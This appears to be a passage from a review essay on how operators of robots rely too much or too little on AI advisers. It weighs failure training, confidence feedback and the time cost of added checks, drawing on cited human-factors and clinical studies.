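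An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse pattern. Practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms. An operator who has practised with false hazard warnings may therefore still trust the adviser when it gives no warning, so training would have to include each kind of failure separately.

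These results partly conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's errors or miss what it fails to report. The missed-alarm training did reduce one such error for a while, but the study counted results from only 23 students, tested them right after the training, and did not use a robot.

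Too much practice with failures could make operators rely too little on the adviser. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures had a stronger effect on people than its correct recommendations. An operator who trains with an adviser that fails one time in five may reject too much advice from one that fails one time in a hundred. Instructors could stage the failures in a few sessions and then let operators work with the adviser at its normal reliability.

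Feedback can also correct operators' confidence in their own decisions. Suppose an operator says they are 90% sure of each of 20 practice decisions and gets 14 right. If feedback leads them to say 70% in future, they will have reason to switch when a calibrated adviser disagrees with 80% confidence. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested how this kind of feedback affected over-reliance, under-reliance and performance when people predicted incomes with an AI that displayed its own confidence. Such feedback might help novices like those who supervised a tunnel robot in Jiang and colleagues' study, because they were confident about interventions that did little good.

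Feedback on an operator's judgment requires many decisions with known outcomes. An operator who gets 14 of 20 decisions right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 48% to 86%. A simulator can supply more decisions quickly, but an operator whose confidence is well calibrated there may not stay well calibrated when working through a real robot's dusty camera.

### Faster decisions or more errors caught

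Several of these remedies slow the operator down to give them time to think, which is not always worth the delay. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that aids improved people's performance and reduced their workload compared with working manually, even though people sometimes followed wrong advice.

In the timed puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, people took 14 seconds longer per puzzle when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and they made about six fewer poor choices per 100 puzzles. That is almost four extra minutes for each poor choice avoided, which is too long if a poor choice only means backing the robot out of a dead end, but worthwhile if it means losing the robot.

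Hiding the AI's answers can also take away useful help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI was unsure. Showing them its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly, though the researchers still see the difference between the two cases as a sign of over-reliance. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. This carried less risk of over-reliance, but when the AI was right, their accuracy was 25 points lower than that of the group shown the two answers.

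Caution matters most when a confident, specific recommendation is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and even among very experienced readers it fell from 82% to 46%.

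A robot crew could accept advice quickly when the robot can easily turn back, but require operators to give their own answer first or take a second look before a drop, a flooded passage or a door that might close behind the robot. This would save most of the time spent on checks and keep them for the worst mistakes. But operators who accept nearly all routine advice get little practice at questioning it, and they may not recognise a passage the robot can't return from.
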